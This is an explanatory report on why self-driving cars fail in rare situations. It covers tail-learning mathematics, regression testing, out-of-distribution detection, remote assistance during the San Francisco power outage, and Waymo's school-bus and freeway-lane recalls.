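In *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) explain mathematically why collecting more driving data is a slow fix. They analyse a small network trained on data in which 90% of the examples are of one common type with two equally good answers. Each common example shows only one of these answers, so it pushes the network's parameters one way or the other at random.

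Let p be the share of training examples that show a rare case, T the number of training steps and d the number of input dimensions. The signal from the rare case grows in proportion to pT and the noise grows in proportion to √(T/d), so the signal-to-noise ratio is about p√(Td). The network can learn the case reliably only when this ratio is at least about 1, which requires roughly 1/(dp²) steps.

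A case that is ten times rarer therefore needs 100 times as many steps. More data of the same kind leaves p unchanged, but showing the rare case ten times as often should cut the number of steps by a factor of 100. This result comes from a deliberately simple network in which a given rare case looks identical every time. Real scenes with hidden officers vary, so a network that repeatedly sees the same 40 clips may memorise them.

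### Effects on ordinary driving

Any of these repairs could make a car better at rare scenes but worse at common ones. Three published tests illustrate how hard it is to tell whether this has happened. *SAIL* (Rao, Liao and colleagues, 2026) trained software to predict the paths of other road users. *HERMES* (Tang, You and colleagues, 2026) trained a planner with written descriptions of hazards. *RAD-LAD* (Ghosh, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2026) added new abilities to a rule-based planner and named the result RAD.

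In two of the tests, the software proposed a path from recorded data, and researchers compared that path with what people did or preferred. In a closed-loop test, the simulator moves the car along the path the software chooses, so an early mistake can lead to a later one. None of the three groups tested its software on a real road.

| System | Kind of test | Rare or hard cases | Ordinary driving |
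|---|---|---|---|
| SAIL (Rao and colleagues) | Recorded data | Final position wrong by 1.58 m; best rival 2.22 m | Average error 0.16 m; best rival 0.14 m |
| HERMES (Tang and colleagues) | Recorded data | Rating of 7.39; best rival 7.17 | No result |
| RAD (Ghosh and colleagues) | Closed-loop simulation | Score of 80.53; older planner 75.19 | Score of 92.31; older planner 92.12 or 93.20 |

SAIL scores each recorded path for prediction error, risk of collision and complexity of movement. During training, it groups similar paths and gives extra weight to those in the same group that the network still represents differently. On the hardest 1% of cases in nuScenes, a public driving dataset, its final error after two seconds was 29% lower than the best rival's. On the easiest 95%, its average error was 14% higher than the best rival's, but the difference was only 2 cm, and its final error was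 slightly lower. Rao and colleagues attribute the trade-off to the emphasis on rare cases.

That comparison defined the hardest cases as those a baseline model predicted badly, which could favour any model with different weaknesses. Rao and colleagues therefore also tested each model on its own worst 1% of cases, this time predicting six seconds ahead. SAIL's final error was 17.21 m, which could put a car in the wrong street and was only 8% better than the best rival's. The hardest cases were also mostly not the most dangerous ones. The reported overlap implies that only about 3% of the hardest 5% were among the 5% with the highest collision risk, no more than chance would produce.

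For HERMES, a vision-language model described the hazards in each scene and advised how to drive through it. The planner used this text together with camera images and the car's recent movement. HERMES had the highest rating in 10 of the 11 categories of the Waymo dataset but scored below the best rival on cyclists (7.17 against 7.40). In a separate test, removing the text lowered the rating from 6.81 to 6.21, while removing the car's recent movement lowered it to 5.51. The text evidently helps, but less than the movement data. The dataset contains only selected rare scenes, so it can't show whether the text makes the planner too cautious on an ordinary street. Tang and colleagues leave closed-loop tests to future work.

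RAD is an example of fixing a failure with explicit rules. The older planner, PDM-Closed, compared 15 possible paths at each moment, but all of them followed a route fixed at the start, so it couldn't change lanes. RAD recalculates the route continuously and considers neighbouring lanes, including those for oncoming traffic. When the way is blocked, it reduces the penalties for leaving the permitted area or driving in the wrong direction. On a separate benchmark with added obstacles and vehicles, RAD scored 72, compared with 42 for PDM-Closed.

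The scenes in the hard test set were selected because PDM-Closed failed in them, so the set is well suited to showing an improvement over that planner. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that many of these scenes were hard only because the planner lacked an ordinary ability. A developer with a long list of rare failures around parked trucks may need a planner that can change lanes more than thousands of clips of trucks.

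It is unclear whether RAD made ordinary driving worse, because the paper gives two scores for PDM-Closed on the ordinary test set. RAD scored 0.19 points higher than one and 0.89 lower than the other. Ghosh and colleagues cite the gain as evidence that RAD had not become specialised in hard scenes. The change is small either way, but the score combines collisions, progress and comfort, so smoother progress elsewhere could offset a few more collisions in oncoming lanes. A developer would need to count those collisions separately.

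### Regressions and overfitting

Average scores hide regressions because gains in some scenes can cancel losses in others. Suppose an old release passes 9,900 of 10,000 replayed scenarios and a new one passes 9,930. The new release may have repaired 80 old failures and introduced 50 new ones. Researchers call a case that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong a negative flip. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026), a study of language models, defines the negative flip rate as

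NFR = P(new version wrong | old version right)

In the example, the rate is 50/9,900, or about 0.5%. Engineers would then read the 50 cases to judge how serious each one is, because a slightly late indicator matters less than driving through a crosswalk with people on it.

*ContinualDrive* (2026), a benchmark for updates to learned driving planners, measures negative flips, which are scenarios that the version in service passes and the update fails. Switching from closed-loop to recorded tests, or comparing with a different earlier version, could reverse whether an update appears to help. The choice of earlier version matters for a company that releases often. If each of ten releases breaks 0.2% of the scenarios that the previous one passed, every release may look acceptable, while the tenth fails up to 2% of the scenarios that worked at the start.

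A repair can also overfit, working on the reported cases without solving the underlying problem. A network might learn to wait at one Austin junction or behind one type of truck. Engineers can detect this by testing the network on variants of the scene that they kept out of training. The variants should include changes absent from the training examples, such as a tram instead of a truck, or a crossing guard in a raincoat instead of a police officer. Random clips from the same recordings are a weaker test because they share a street, a day and often an officer with the training clips.

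The test set also needs scenes in which the car should go. The invented results below show why.

| Share of scenes passed (invented) | Austin crash scene | Held-out variants in which the car should wait | Held-out variants in which it should go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old software | 0% | 35% | 97% |
| Repair A: memorised the scene | 100% | 38% | 97% |
| Repair B: waits for anyone in a bright vest | 100% | 96% | 52% |
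| Repair C: remembers the command | 100% | 94% | 96% |

All three repairs pass a test on the scene from the crash report. But Repair B would stop the car behind road workers and cyclists, which might cause rear-end crashes.

*Bug2Scenario* (2026) describes software that generates such variants from a failure and records whether the original cause is still present in each. An engineer who counted only collisions could misjudge a repair. After the repair, the car might enter the junction because it misread a traffic light, which is a separate fault. It might also have forgotten the command again but waited because a pedestrian was in the way.

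### Whether the rate has fallen

A developer can limit the damage from an undetected regression by releasing an update to part of the fleet first. If 5% of 4,500 cars get the update and each drives 100 miles a day, they cover 22,500 miles a day. An error that occurs every 10,000 miles will probably appear on the first or second day. One that occurs every 10 million miles would take more than a year, on average, to appear, so a staged release can't replace testing before release.

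After the full release, the developer compares the number of errors before and after. Suppose the cars forgot a hidden person's command 10 times in the 5 million miles before the repair and 3 times in the 5 million miles after it. If the repair did nothing and the events are independent, each of the 13 events was equally likely to fall in either period. The chance of 3 or fewer falling in the second period is the same as the chance of 3 or fewer heads in 13 coin tosses:

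P = (1 + 13 + 78 + 286) / 2¹³ = 378/8,192 ≈ 4.6%

This is a one-sided conditional binomial test. It gives the chance of such a large drop if the repair had no effect, which is not the same as the chance that the repair failed. The drop is reasonable evidence of an improvement, but the size of the improvement is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval for the change running from a fall of about 95% to a rise of about 16%. When there were very few events before the repair, even having none afterwards is weak evidence that it worked. If the repair had no effect, the probability of going from 4 events to none would be 6.3%, so at least 5 earlier events are needed to get below 5%.

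The calculation also assumes that the cars met the triggering condition equally often in both periods. Many of the people who direct traffic are school crossing guards, so if the second period includes the school holidays, the cars may meet half as many people directing traffic in the same number of miles. If the repair did nothing, each event would then have a one-in-three chance of falling in the second period, and the probability of 3 or fewer falling there would rise from 4.6% to 32%. Similarly, a company that starts driving on freeways adds millions of miles with hardly any hand signals, so its errors per mile fall even though the software is no better. Errors per mile also fall if the developer counts them while a routing change is still keeping cars away from stadiums.

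Errors per encounter are therefore a better measure than errors per mile. The developer can search its logs for every scene with a person directing traffic and count how many went wrong, using the same search for both periods. It should also check that the encounters were similarly difficult, since a guard on a quiet street is easier to follow than an officer behind a row of buses.

Developers tend to start a repair after an unusually bad month. The next month is likely to be better even if nobody changes anything, so a useless repair can seem to work. Leaving the cluster of events that prompted the repair out of the comparison reduces this bias. A developer that tests 20 useless repairs at the 5% significance level should also expect one of them to look successful by chance.

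Running both versions at the same time avoids most of these problems. If the developer assigns the update to cars at random, both groups meet the same holidays, weather and routes. But the groups need to be similar in size. If 5% of the fleet had the update and the fleet made 13 errors, there would be a 51% chance that none occurred in the updated cars even if the repair did nothing. An even split would be far more informative, but it would leave half the fleet driving with a known fault. If the error could kill someone, the developer would have to keep the cars without the update away from the scenes where it occurs, and those cars would then provide no comparison.

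## What the vehicle does in a situation it was not prepared for

A developer can fix only the failures it has found, so its cars will keep encountering situations they were not prepared for. The car then has to detect that something is unusual and choose a safe response, such as slowing down, requesting help from a person or stopping. Either step can go wrong. In Austin, the taxi apparently detected nothing unusual after traffic hid the officer. During a power failure in San Francisco in December 2025, so many taxis requested help at once that some blocked the road while waiting for an answer.

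### Noticing an unfamiliar scene

To illustrate unfamiliar scenes, Koopman describes a car trained only on data from dry days and wet days. A damp road after rain is somewhere between the two, and the software may arbitrarily treat it as dry or wet. A frozen or flooded road is very different from anything in the training data, so the software has no basis for a response.

Low confidence is the simplest sign that the vehicle has encountered something unfamiliar. A classifier trained to recognize only cars, cyclists and pedestrians typically divides 100% of the probability among those three classes, whatever is in front of the camera. If it sees a horse, it may split the probability evenly between two classes, which is a useful warning, but it may also label the horse a cyclist with 97% confidence and give no warning. Koopman considers over-confidence in edge cases typical of machine learning,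 and says that getting a car to detect when it needs help is far from solved.

Developers can better estimate uncertainty by training several networks from different random starting points. Suppose five networks put the probability that a half-hidden figure is directing traffic at 95%, 80%, 60%, 30% and 10%, an average of 55%. The wide spread suggests that the training data did not determine how to interpret such a figure. If all five had given 55%, the scene would probably be familiar but ambiguous. However, all five networks may miss a person in a yellow raincoat if their training data included no yellow raincoats.

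Software can also measure how far a scene lies from the training data. Suppose a wetness score averages 0 on the dry training days and 10 on an equal number of wet ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. A damp road scores 5, which is the overall average, so a detector that measures distance from that average would rate the road as typical. A detector that measures distance from the nearest group's average would place it five standard deviations away. Neither detector would have helped much in Austin, because the junction looked ordinary.

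The car can also check whether its sensors disagree. When the lidar and the camera software conflict, at least one is wrong, and the car can slow down before working out which. This check fails when the same condition misleads both, as heavy snow can.

A runtime monitor checks the planned path against simple rules while the car is driving, and it can veto the plan even if the scene looks familiar. One possible rule is that the car must be able to stop within the distance it can see to be clear. At speed v, with a delay of t seconds and a braking rate of a, stopping takes

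vt + v²/(2a)

At 30 mph, with half a second's delay and braking at 6 m/s², the car needs about 22 metres to stop. If a parked vehicle hides everything beyond 15 metres, the monitor would limit the car to about 24 mph, whatever is behind the vehicle. The monitor has to detect objects independently, though, because one that shared the Munich van's list of objects would have approved the van's plan to accelerate into a bus that the van had lost track of.

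### Why most alarms are false

Unfamiliar scenes are rare, so even an accurate detector raises mostly false alarms. Suppose one scene in 10,000 is unfamiliar, and a detector raises an alarm in 95% of unfamiliar scenes and 1% of ordinary ones. The table shows the expected result for a million scenes, of which 100 are unfamiliar.

| Illustrative detector | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
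|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Two independent detectors that must both raise an alarm | 90 | 100 | 47% |

The second detector removes 99% of the false alarms but doubles the number of unfamiliar scenes missed, from 5 to 10. False alarms fall this much only if the two detectors make independent errors, and low sun could easily set off both.

A developer can raise the threshold for an alarm, but the car will then miss more unfamiliar scenes. The right threshold depends on how the car responds to an alarm. Slowing down for a few seconds causes little disruption, so weak evidence is enough to justify it, while stopping in a traffic lane needs much stronger evidence. Requesting remote assistance also causes little disruption if somebody answers quickly.

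### When stopping is dangerous

Slowing from 40 to 25 mph shortens the braking distance by 61%, because braking distance grows with the square of speed. Slowing down also gives the sensors more time to observe the scene, and leaving a larger gap behind the vehicle in front lets the sensors see more of the road ahead. But slowing down isn't enough if the car shouldn't continue at all, as on the flooded road.

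The car can also stop, which is usually safe on a quiet street but may be the worst choice on a freeway. A driver going 65 mph who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 104 metres to stop. If a truck changes lanes and reveals a stopped car 50 metres ahead, a driver who can't swerve will hit it at about 61 mph.

A car in trouble on a freeway needs to leave the traffic lane before it stops. Aurora (2026), a self-driving truck company, told US Senator Edward Markey that a truck whose request for help goes unanswered would make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. In its letter to the senator, Waymo described a tool for moving a car that has already stopped in the lane beside the shoulder. A specially trained agent can prompt the car to creep forward at 2 mph, with the steering at fixed angles, until it is out of the lane. At that speed, the car would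 take 22 seconds to travel 20 metres. As of February 2026, Waymo had never used the tool outside training.

A train can't steer around a stationary car and usually needs a much longer distance to stop than a road vehicle does. A self-driving car should therefore enter a level crossing only if there is room for it on the far side, and if its confidence drops halfway across, it should normally finish crossing.

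A car that stops in front of a fire engine may be in no danger itself, but it endangers the people waiting for the engine. A rule that treats every stationary car as safe would still count that stop as a success. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) mentions a Waymo car that blocked an ambulance heading to a mass shooting in Austin.

The legal scholar Smith argues in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that the SAE definitions should set a minimum standard for the minimal risk condition. In Smith's view, if a car waits for remote assistance by pausing in a live lane in a way that a human driver would not, its system is arguably Level 3 rather than Level 4.

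### Remote assistance in practice

Koopman regards companies' use of remote assistants as an admission that they can't train cars for every edge case. He considers a robotaxi service a hybrid of computer and human driver, and thinks it isn't yet viable without the human except in very limited conditions. Its safety depends on the car requesting help when it needs it, and on the assistant understanding the scene, having enough time and control to solve the problem, and rarely making a mistake that the car can't correct.

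Operators describe a more modest role for remote agents. Waymo says its car sends a question to an available agent certified for that kind of request. The agent answers or suggests a path, and the car decides whether to use the advice. Waymo also says the car resolves the vast majority of its questions before an agent answers. Motional, another robotaxi developer, told the senator that its cars stop safely and send an agent a proposed plan, which the agent can approve or replace.

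*Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, compares seven companies' replies. The table combines its figures for transmission delay with the companies' own descriptions of what remote staff can do.

| Company | Most that remote staff can do | One-way transmission delay |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Give information or advice | Not disclosed |
| May Mobility | Suggest or approve a driving choice | 100–140 ms; 500 ms at worst |
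| Motional | Approve or suggest a path | 300 ms to the agent, 80 ms back |
| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | 200 ms |
| Tesla | Drive the car at up to 10 mph, as a last resort | Not disclosed |
| Waymo | Suggest a path, or prompt a stopped car to leave a fast lane at 2 mph | 150 ms from US centres, 250 ms from abroad (medians) |
| Zoox | Suggest a path | 333 ms at worst |

The senator's office considers the range of delays a serious risk, citing research suggesting that 300 ms can make remote driving dangerous. It acknowledges that nobody has established a comparable limit for remote assistance. The assistant's thinking time probably matters much more than these delays. At 30 mph, a car travels about 3 metres in 250 ms but 134 metres in 10 seconds. Waymo puts its average total response time at "a matter of seconds", though a few responses could take much longer. Koopman estimates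 that an assistant may need tens of seconds just to understand a complex scene.

All seven companies refused to disclose how often remote staff help their cars, but Motional said that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% in 2026. This suggests that its cars got better at driving round obstacles, but the percentages don't show whether the total number of requests rose or fell. Waymo says its requests per mile have fallen substantially and that the raw number is a poor measure of its system, because the cars often request help when they could safely proceed without it. The base-rate calculation supports Waymo's point that many requests may be unnecessary, but that doesn't justify withholding the number that were necessary.

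The companies also say their cars would reject dangerous advice. A car can do this when it detects the danger itself, and Waymo has published a video of one delaying a suggested manoeuvre because a cyclist was approaching. Koopman's counterexample is a car that requests remote help because it can't tell whether a traffic light is red, and so has no good way to check the answer. A wrong remote answer has already led a Waymo car to pass a stopped school bus illegally, according to the senator's office.

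Remote assistance can cover the rare situations in which a car can safely wait for help. A remote worker couldn't help if a child ran into the road a second before impact, and Waymo says it doesn't design its requests for avoiding imminent collisions. Koopman goes too far when he attributes every robotaxi incident in the news to a failure of remote assistance, because he counts any case in which the car didn't ask for help in time, which would include the one with the child.

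He has a stronger case when he asks for evidence that the assistance works. Waymo hired the certification company TÜV SÜD to audit its programme in 2025, and the auditors confirmed that its policies and practices followed an industry guide. Following a guide doesn't show how often agents answer correctly. Waymo already measures its agents' correctness and handling time, so it could publish error rates and the longest waits. It could also search its logs for scenes in which a car should have asked for help but didn't. Motional says remote assistance has never contributed to a crash or near miss involving its cars, while Waymo and May Mobility kept their answers to that question confidential.

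Staffing determines how long the cars wait. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 agents on duty worldwide for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. If each request takes 30 seconds, 70 agents can answer 140 a minute. Waymo's cars drive about 4 million miles a week, or 400 miles a minute, so the agents could handle one request every three miles. That would probably be ample on an ordinary day, when different cars have trouble at different times.

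### The San Francisco power failure

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco, and traffic signals went dark across the city. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but occasionally ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Requests came in faster than staff could answer them, and waiting cars added to the congestion.

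*San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that city officials cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. KQED and SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, describe the figure as more than 1,500 vehicles. That would be about half of Waymo's fleet across six cities, so it seems more plausible that the figure counts stoppages and that some cars stopped more than once. This is one long stoppage for every four or five dark signals crossed, although some cars may have stopped away from these signals.

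At least three of the stalled cars directly hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation, SFCTA reported. City buses also got stuck behind stalled taxis, and Local News Matters lists stopped trains among the day's disruptions. Waymo's roadside crews and tow trucks retrieved 62 cars, and first responders moved two more, a company spokesman told KQED.

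The surge that stranded the vehicles also overwhelmed Waymo's hotline for first responders, the main way of getting the cars moved. City dispatchers called it 31 times, and one waited on hold for 53 minutes, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. The fire department's deputy chief told the hearing that even when firefighters get through, remote staff sometimes can't move a car.

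A fleet can reach this point quickly. Suppose 1,000 cars each meet a dark signal after every two minutes of driving and send a request at every one. All 70 agents from the earlier example serve them, answering 140 requests a minute, so each car gets an answer only about once every seven minutes (1,000/140). It spends two of those minutes driving and five waiting. If the cars sent requests at only one signal in four, they would make at most 125 requests a minute and would hardly wait at all. The real numbers are unknown, but this is how a policy that works in a small outage can fail badly in a large one. Waymo says this happened with its confirmation requests, which it introduced as a precaution early in its deployment.

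Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the stoppage looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. That distinction is not entirely clear, because the software contained the rule that made the cars request help. Each request may have made sense for a single car, so engineers testing cars one at a time could easily have missed the problem. Smith, writing soon after the outage, suggested that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests could have lengthened the delays. He also noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff would need to free them in a particular order rather than treat each request separately.

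During the outage, Waymo paused its service, had its cars pull over and brought them back to depots in waves. It has since changed the software so that it can alert the whole fleet to a regional outage. Wang reports that cars that receive the alert no longer need to request confirmation at dark signals. In the model above, this would eliminate the queue. It also removes a safety check, and Waymo hasn't published figures on how often agents used to stop a car from making a mistake. The company also says it has improved its staffing for major incidents and how it prioritises problems. At the March 2026 hearing, it declined to say how long its cars had blocked traffic or when it would have more capacity.

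The new software deals with one cause of a surge in requests for remote help. After an earthquake, cars might need help with rubble, broken roads and people walking in the street, and an instruction about dark traffic signals would not cover any of these. Koopman wants companies to plan for such events, including by having extra staff available. Zoox told Markey that it tracks how busy its remote staff are and can add staff or put fewer robotaxis on the road. Missy Cummings, an expert at George Mason University, thinks the outage shows a need to regulate how operators use remote assistance, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025).

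### Planners that reason in language

Cars would need less human help if their software could work out what to do in an odd scene. Some researchers hope to achieve this with vision-language models, which can describe a scene in words before choosing an action. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Dual-Process Planning for Autonomous Driving with Structured Scene Knowledge*, built a planner that reasons this way only when a scene looks difficult:

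1. A small network examines the image from the front camera and estimates the probability that the scene is complex.
2. If the probability is below 0.7, the language model chooses an action directly, such as keeping its speed or turning left.
3. Otherwise, the model first fills in a fixed form covering road conditions, critical objects, available lanes and its reasons, and then chooses an action.

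During training, a program checked the completed forms against simple rules. For example, if the form lists a pedestrian in the car's path, the action must be to slow down or stop. If the form marks something important as uncertain, the car must not accelerate. The model received a higher reward when the forms followed these rules. The rules resemble those of a runtime monitor, but Yang and colleagues used them for training and scoring, not to veto plans on a moving car.

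The consistency score is the share of complex scenes in which the form and the action break none of the rules. It was 97.20% on the standard test and averaged 85.18% on six sets of unusual scenes, each with about 100 examples.

| Test scenes | Correct action | Consistency score | Complex scenes wrongly treated as simple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard test | 80.1% | 97.2% | 6.7% |
| Construction zones | 66.8% | 89.1% | 16.7% |
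| Poor visibility in rain or snow | 59.7% | 80.9% | 33.8% |
| Traffic signs | 56.9% | 78.8% | 38.6% |
| Average of all six unusual sets | 65.5% | 85.2% | 25.1% |

The fall in correct actions matters more than the fall in consistency, because a plan can be consistent and wrong. If the model overlooks a stop sign, it leaves the sign off the form, and driving on then counts as consistent. Two language models without driving training scored 72% and 74% for consistency but chose the correct action only 18% and 13% of the time. The trained planner's 97.20% for consistency also makes it look better than it is, because its training reward came from the same rules used to score it.

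The network that decides when to reason was less accurate in the scenes that most needed reasoning. Rain and snow can hide the small obstacles and lane markings that would mark a scene as difficult. Relevant signs are often small or at the edge of the image. Each set has only about 100 scenes, so the accuracy figures have a margin of error of roughly 10 percentage points, but the drop from the standard test is too large to be chance.

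Lowering the threshold from 0.7 to 0.6 cut the share of complex scenes missed on the standard test from 6.65% to 3.42%. It added 42 ms to the average response time, enough for a car at 30 mph to travel about half a metre. Yang and colleagues kept 0.7 because the lower setting triggered unnecessary reasoning about many simple scenes. A developer more worried about missed hazards might choose 0.6, since it made the planner's actions no less accurate overall. Reasoning about every scene, however, reduced accuracy from 80.1% to 77.9%, and in one example the model wrongly identified a hazard on an empty road and chose to slow down. The planner has never controlled a car, even in simulation. It chose one action for each recorded scene, so the tests can't show whether it would recover from a wrong choice a second later.

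## School buses and closed freeway lanes, two failures that continued after a fix

Waymo has twice updated its driverless fleet to correct an error, and both times its cars later made what looked like the same error. They drove past stopped school buses in autumn 2025 and into freeway lanes that road crews had closed in spring 2026. Waymo reported both defects to NHTSA in filings that give dates and causes companies seldom publish. At least one of the later school-bus violations had a different cause from the one Waymo had fixed. Waymo has not published a cause for the later freeway errors.

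### A new release and an old rule

A US school bus flashes red lights and extends a stop sign on an arm while children get on or off. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta, Georgia, approached the right side of a stopped bus from a side street. It stopped, then drove round the front of the bus, close to children who were getting off, and continued past the extended stop sign on the other side. A local television station broadcast a video, and NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October because of this one media report, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, so the agency thought it very likely that similar incidents had already happened.

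ConsumerAffairs' *How do self-driving cars behave around school buses?* quotes Waymo's first explanation of the Atlanta incident, that the lights and stop sign were not visible from the car's angle. The company also said it had already made improvements. In a December filing to NHTSA, published as *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo gave a different cause for a series of events.

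Waymo's software had long included a feature that stops its cars from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a school bus could calculate that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and move off to clear the way while the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop sign out.

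This can happen without anyone changing the feature itself. As a made-up example, suppose a car moves whenever the software estimates a more than 50% chance that it is blocking a priority vehicle. If the old release estimated 20% for a waiting school bus and the new one estimates 60%, the car starts to drive off. The new predictions could still be more accurate on average, so a test of the prediction software alone might show an improvement. To catch this regression, engineers would have to replay recorded bus stops through the whole system and check whether the car stayed still. Waymo did not describe its pre-release tests in the filing, so outsiders can't tell whether it skipped such a replay or ran one that lacked the right scenes.

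| Date | Waymo's account of the school-bus defect |
|---|---|
| Mid-September 2025 | The August release reaches most of the fleet |
| 22 September | In the first known event, a car slows to 5 mph for a bus, then continues too early |
| October | Engineers investigate a rise in such events and identify the cause |
| 30 October | A safety committee decides to release a hotfix outside the normal schedule |
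| 5–17 November | The hotfix reaches all 3,067 affected cars in stages |
| 2 December | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall |

The first known event happened on the same day as the Atlanta incident, but Waymo did not name the city, and the descriptions differ slightly. If it was the same event, Waymo gave two different explanations of it. Waymo says its own monitoring identified the event, but doesn't say whether the television video prompted the October investigation. Knowing that would help outsiders judge how well the monitoring works. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo how it had learned of each incident.

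The last car was updated 56 days after the first known event. Waymo linked 12 citations to the defect, dated from 25 September to 14 November, with the last coming two weeks after the company had decided on a hotfix.

### The school district's request

In November 2025, the Austin Independent School District, whose buses carry cameras, listed 19 violations since the start of the school year, more than the 12 in Waymo's filing. In one, the car drove past the bus just after a student had crossed in front of the car and while the student was still in the road, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). Some of the 19 may have produced no citation, and others may have had a different cause, but Waymo's total doesn't show which.

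The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road when school buses run, from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m., according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025). Waymo declined. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company considered its recent software changes sufficient.

BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* reports that the district disagreed because it had counted at least five violations after Waymo told it about a fix. The staged release could explain some of these, but only Waymo knows which software version each car was running. A car that passed a bus on 10 November might still have had the old version, in which case the violation is not evidence of whether the fix worked.

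Tanya Topka, director of NHTSA's defects office, wrote to Waymo asking whether it would stop driving at those hours, had a fix and would file a recall. On 1 December, after Waymo's 20th citation, the district published its videos, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Waymo issuing recall over safety concerns involving school buses*. Waymo's Safety Board decided on the recall the next day. The timing suggests that outside pressure played a part, although the filing mentions neither the district nor Topka's questions. Every affected car had already received the hotfix, so the recall changed nothing on the road, but it put the cause on the public record and gave NHTSA a dated remedy to check later violations against.

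### A remote agent's wrong answer

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus in Austin stopped to pick up children on a road with two through-lanes in each direction. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it. The car then sent a remote assistance agent in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop signs were still out. The NTSB gives this account in its preliminary report. Nobody was hurt.

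The November hotfix prevented cars from moving off to avoid blocking another vehicle, but it could not correct a wrong answer from a person. The car's first response was right, and the hotfix may even have helped it wait. An engineer who counted only violations would conclude that the hotfix had failed, while one who looked only for the old cause might conclude that it had worked. A developer needs to count all violations to measure the danger to children, and to count those with the old cause to see whether a particular change worked.

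As with the unclear traffic light in Koopman's example, the car had little basis for rejecting the agent's answer. Even careful agents could produce many violations this way. If the fleet sent this question 1,000 times a week and agents got it wrong once in 500 times, cars would illegally pass two buses a week. That is more than the average of 1.5 a week that the Las Vegas Review-Journal reports for Austin in autumn 2025. A stricter design would keep the car stopped until it detected that the lights were off and the sign had folded away, whatever the agent said. This might add a minute's wait at a bus stop, which is a minor harm compared with hitting a child.

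The preliminary report doesn't show what the agent could see, how long the agent took to answer or what other checks the software made before moving. NHTSA had asked about some of this in a letter of 3 December, which told Waymo to explain the criteria by which the software or a remote agent decides that a car may pass a stopped school bus. Waymo's reply was due on 20 January, eight days after the agent's mistake.

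The NTSB is also investigating similar incidents in Austin, including one on 14 January that involved a bus on a special-needs route. It has not yet determined a probable cause for any of them. According to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, the investigation was expected to take 12 to 14 months, which would put its end in early 2027.

### The comparison with human drivers

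Five human drivers also passed the bus on 12 January, one of them directly behind the Waymo car. Human drivers often break this law, and Waymo has cited this in its defence. In December 2025 its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said that the November updates had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses. When the NTSB opened its investigation, he told CBS News that the cars safely handled thousands of school-bus encounters a week across the country. He also praised the Austin district for reducing human violations from more than 10,000 a year.

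A fair comparison requires the number of violations per encounter for both groups. Waymo has given only a rough national number of encounters for its own cars, and the figure of 10,000 violations is for human drivers in Austin alone. At 1.5 violations a week, Waymo's cars would commit about 54 in a 36-week school year, or 0.5% of 10,000. For Waymo's claim to hold, its cars would have to account for more than about 0.5% of all encounters with stopped school buses in Austin. Below that share, they broke the law more often per encounter than human drivers did.

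CBS News reports at least four violations between the November update and late January, a period with about seven school weeks. This lowers the break-even share to about 0.2%. But human violations have since fallen from 10,000, which raises both break-even shares. The public can't make the comparison, but NHTSA may be able to, because it asked Waymo how many times each of its cars had encountered a stopped school bus.

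The district responded to Waymo's assurances by asking it to stop driving at bus times and by publishing the videos. A favourable comparison with human drivers would not fully answer that request, because retraining thousands of people is difficult, whereas Waymo can keep its entire fleet away from buses until it has found and repaired a shared fault. The comparison is more relevant to whether the cars should be on the road at all than to whether Waymo should have paused them while it worked on a known defect.

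### NHTSA checks the repair

In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, to find out whether the 2025 remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. The query covers 2,895 vehicles. Most of the incidents happened after Waymo said the remedy was complete, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. NHTSA has not found that the remedy failed.

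The repair could have reduced incidents even if most of them happened after it. The defect was active for about eight weeks before the update was complete. If the later incidents continued until the end of March, they were spread over about 15 school weeks. If the repair did nothing, about 65% of the incidents would be expected after it, since 15 of the 23 weeks were. If it cut the weekly number by 40%, slightly more than half would still be expected after it. Waymo's total mileage roughly doubled over the winter, so a 40% cut in the weekly number would mean about 70% fewer incidents per mile.

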